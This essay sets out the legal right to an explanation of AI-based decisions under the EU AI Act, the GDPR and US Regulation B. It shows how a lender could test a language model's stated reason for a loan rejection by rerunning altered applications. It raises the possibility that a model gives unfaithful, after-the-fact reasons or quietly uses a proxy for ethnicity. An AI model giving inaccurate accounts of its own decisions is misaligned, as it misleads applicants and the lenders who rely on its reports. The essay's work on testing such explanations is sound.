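Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", in the wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*.

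Annex III, the relevant list of high-risk systems, includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists the exceptions, including safety components in critical infrastructure and cases where other EU law already provides for an explanation.

It is less clear when the right takes effect. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX of the Act, while the main duties for high-risk systems are in Chapter III. One could argue that the right has applied since 2 August 2026, or that it has little to apply to until the rules for high-risk systems start.

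Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, which most naturally means the factors that influenced it. It does not require a description of the computation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring an account of the procedure. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied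 to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

This judgment requires an explanation of the procedure but allows evidence of what influenced the decision to serve as one. That is a sensible compromise for a person who wants to contest a decision, although it leaves the procedure partly unexplained. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

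In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders that reject an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be an adequate reason.

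None of these provisions mentions explanations that a model writes about its own decision. They place the duty on the organisation that uses the system, and that organisation can't meet it just by passing on the model's text. If a lender passes on a model's explanation that cites income, and the decision depended on something else, the lender has given the wrong reason, even if the text is convincing.

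### Testing the reason given for a rejected loan

Suppose a lender gives a language model an application from a woman with an income of €28,000. The model rejects it and explains that her income is too low for the amount requested. This is a claim about influence, so the lender can test it by changing the income and running the case again. Because answers vary between runs, the lender should repeat each version many times. The effect of changing a detail $k$ is

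$$\Delta_k = P(\text{reject} \mid x) - P(\text{reject} \mid x_{k \to k'})$$

where $x$ is the original application and $x_{k \to k'}$ is the same application with that detail changed. The figures below are made up. In pattern A, both details matter separately. In pattern B, either one is enough for a rejection.

| Version of the application | Rejections in 100 runs, pattern A | Rejections in 100 runs, pattern B |
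|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 94 |
| Income raised to €40,000 | 41 | 92 |
| Different postcode | 58 | 93 |
| Both changes | 6 | 8 |

In pattern A, raising the income lowers the rejection rate by 53 points, so the explanation correctly cited income as a factor. Changing the postcode lowers the rate by 36 points, so the explanation left out another important factor. An applicant who relies on it might spend two years getting a better-paid job, although moving house or challenging the use of her postcode would also have improved her chances.

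In pattern B, the two details together account for nearly all the rejections, as the last row shows, but changing either one alone makes no noticeable difference. A tester who only changed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model had invented its reason.

The size and realism of each change also matter. Raising the income to €29,000 might have no effect even if income was decisive, while €300,000 would be unusual for someone in her job and might change the model's answer by suggesting fraud. Comparing real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids this problem, and a lender could do this with past applications.

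The lender can also compare the model's explanations. Suppose the model cited an income of €28,000 as a reason for rejecting the original application, but approves the version with the new postcode and says that the same income is sufficient. This suggests that it is producing reasons to fit each outcome. The lender could also show another model only the application and the word "rejected", and ask why it was rejected. If that model also cites income, an outsider could have guessed the original explanation from the application and the decision alone.

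Results from a related task suggest where to look for misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues had models predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each detail they compared how often an explanation misled all five predictors when that detail changed and when it stayed the same:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{detail changed})}{P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{detail unchanged})}$$

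The ratio was about 1.4 for education and 1.25 for occupation, but close to 1 for sex, race and age. The researchers think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the details most relevant to the task, and see little sign that the models are hiding social bias. Data about earnings can't show whether the same is true for loans, but the result is a reason to test ordinary financial factors as carefully as sensitive ones.

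Even a complete set of reruns doesn't establish which procedure the model used. In pattern A, the model might add up penalties for a low income and a bad postcode, form a single estimate of the risk of default, or use the postcode to infer the applicant's ethnic background and penalize her for it. All three procedures could produce the same rejection rates, but they would give the applicant very different grounds for a complaint.

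To find out whether the model had made such a guess, researchers would have to look for it in the activations, then alter it while leaving the application unchanged. If rejections then fell, that would be strong evidence that the guess influenced the decision, but it would not show how the model weighed the guess against her income.

### Whether to offer these accounts at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge models' accounts by their *actionability*, or how well they help people make and act on informed decisions. They suggest using models to put the results of more reliable methods into plain language, to supply arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh, and to present several points of view. For instance, a model would give a doctor the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor would make the decision.

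This works when the reader can check the argument regardless of where it came from. A doctor can judge whether high blood pressure and abdominal pain point to preeclampsia without knowing whether the model considered either. The rejected applicant can't check the claim that income decided her case in the same way, because it is about the decision itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this limit, writing that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. But they also propose treating accounts as arguments rather than as faithful descriptions. These positions are compatible only if readers know whether they have been given an argument or a faithful description, and Palod and colleagues' participants evidently did not.

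Usefulness is also easy to mismeasure. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend experiments that test whether explanations improve decisions, but an explanation can raise a user's accuracy just by making them more compliant. For yes-or-no questions, the user's accuracy is

$$A = q\,a + (1-q)(1-b)$$

where $q$ is the share of the model's answers that are right, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the user accepts right and wrong ones. With the rates from Kim and colleagues, explanations raise accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 29% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and the rates stayed the same, explanations would raise accuracy from 63% to 72%, and sources to only 69%, even though sources were better at helping people reject wrong answers. A user who accepted everything without reading would score 90%. A fair test of usefulness therefore has to report $a$ and $b$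 separately.

A stricter position is that an account should count as evidence only after someone has validated it. This suits auditors and lenders, but testing a sample of a model's accounts gives an error rate, which is little help in judging whether the account given to a particular applicant is accurate. The rate can also change when the developer updates the model or the lender rewords the prompt.

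Testing each account separately avoids these problems, but then the test results are the explanation. A lender who has found that income and postcode both mattered can simply tell the applicant that. The model's account helped the lender decide what to test, and a model could also help put the results into words. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can distort even test results by leaving things out or inventing causes, so someone has to compare the final text with the results.

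The most restrictive position is that developers should not present models' accounts as explanations of their answers. Sarkar's claim that models have no access to their own computation is too strong to support a permanent ban, because there is evidence that later passes can sometimes use earlier activations. The user studies are a better argument for the restriction, because readers take a fluent justification for a description of how the model worked. Developers could correctly label most of these texts "reasons that support this answer", and users would lose nothing they could have relied on.

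It is unclear whether a different heading would change how people respond. Bo and colleagues tested several ways of making people more careful with models' answers, including a standing disclaimer, but later papers summarise the results differently. Marusich and colleagues report that the disclaimers tended to improve people's judgement about when to rely on the model, whereas Palod and colleagues report that the measures reduced excessive reliance without improving that judgement.

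Withholding accounts altogether would also make it harder for observers to predict a model's other decisions. This loss is small for a loan decision, since the lender can rerun the case and tell the applicant which factors changed the result.
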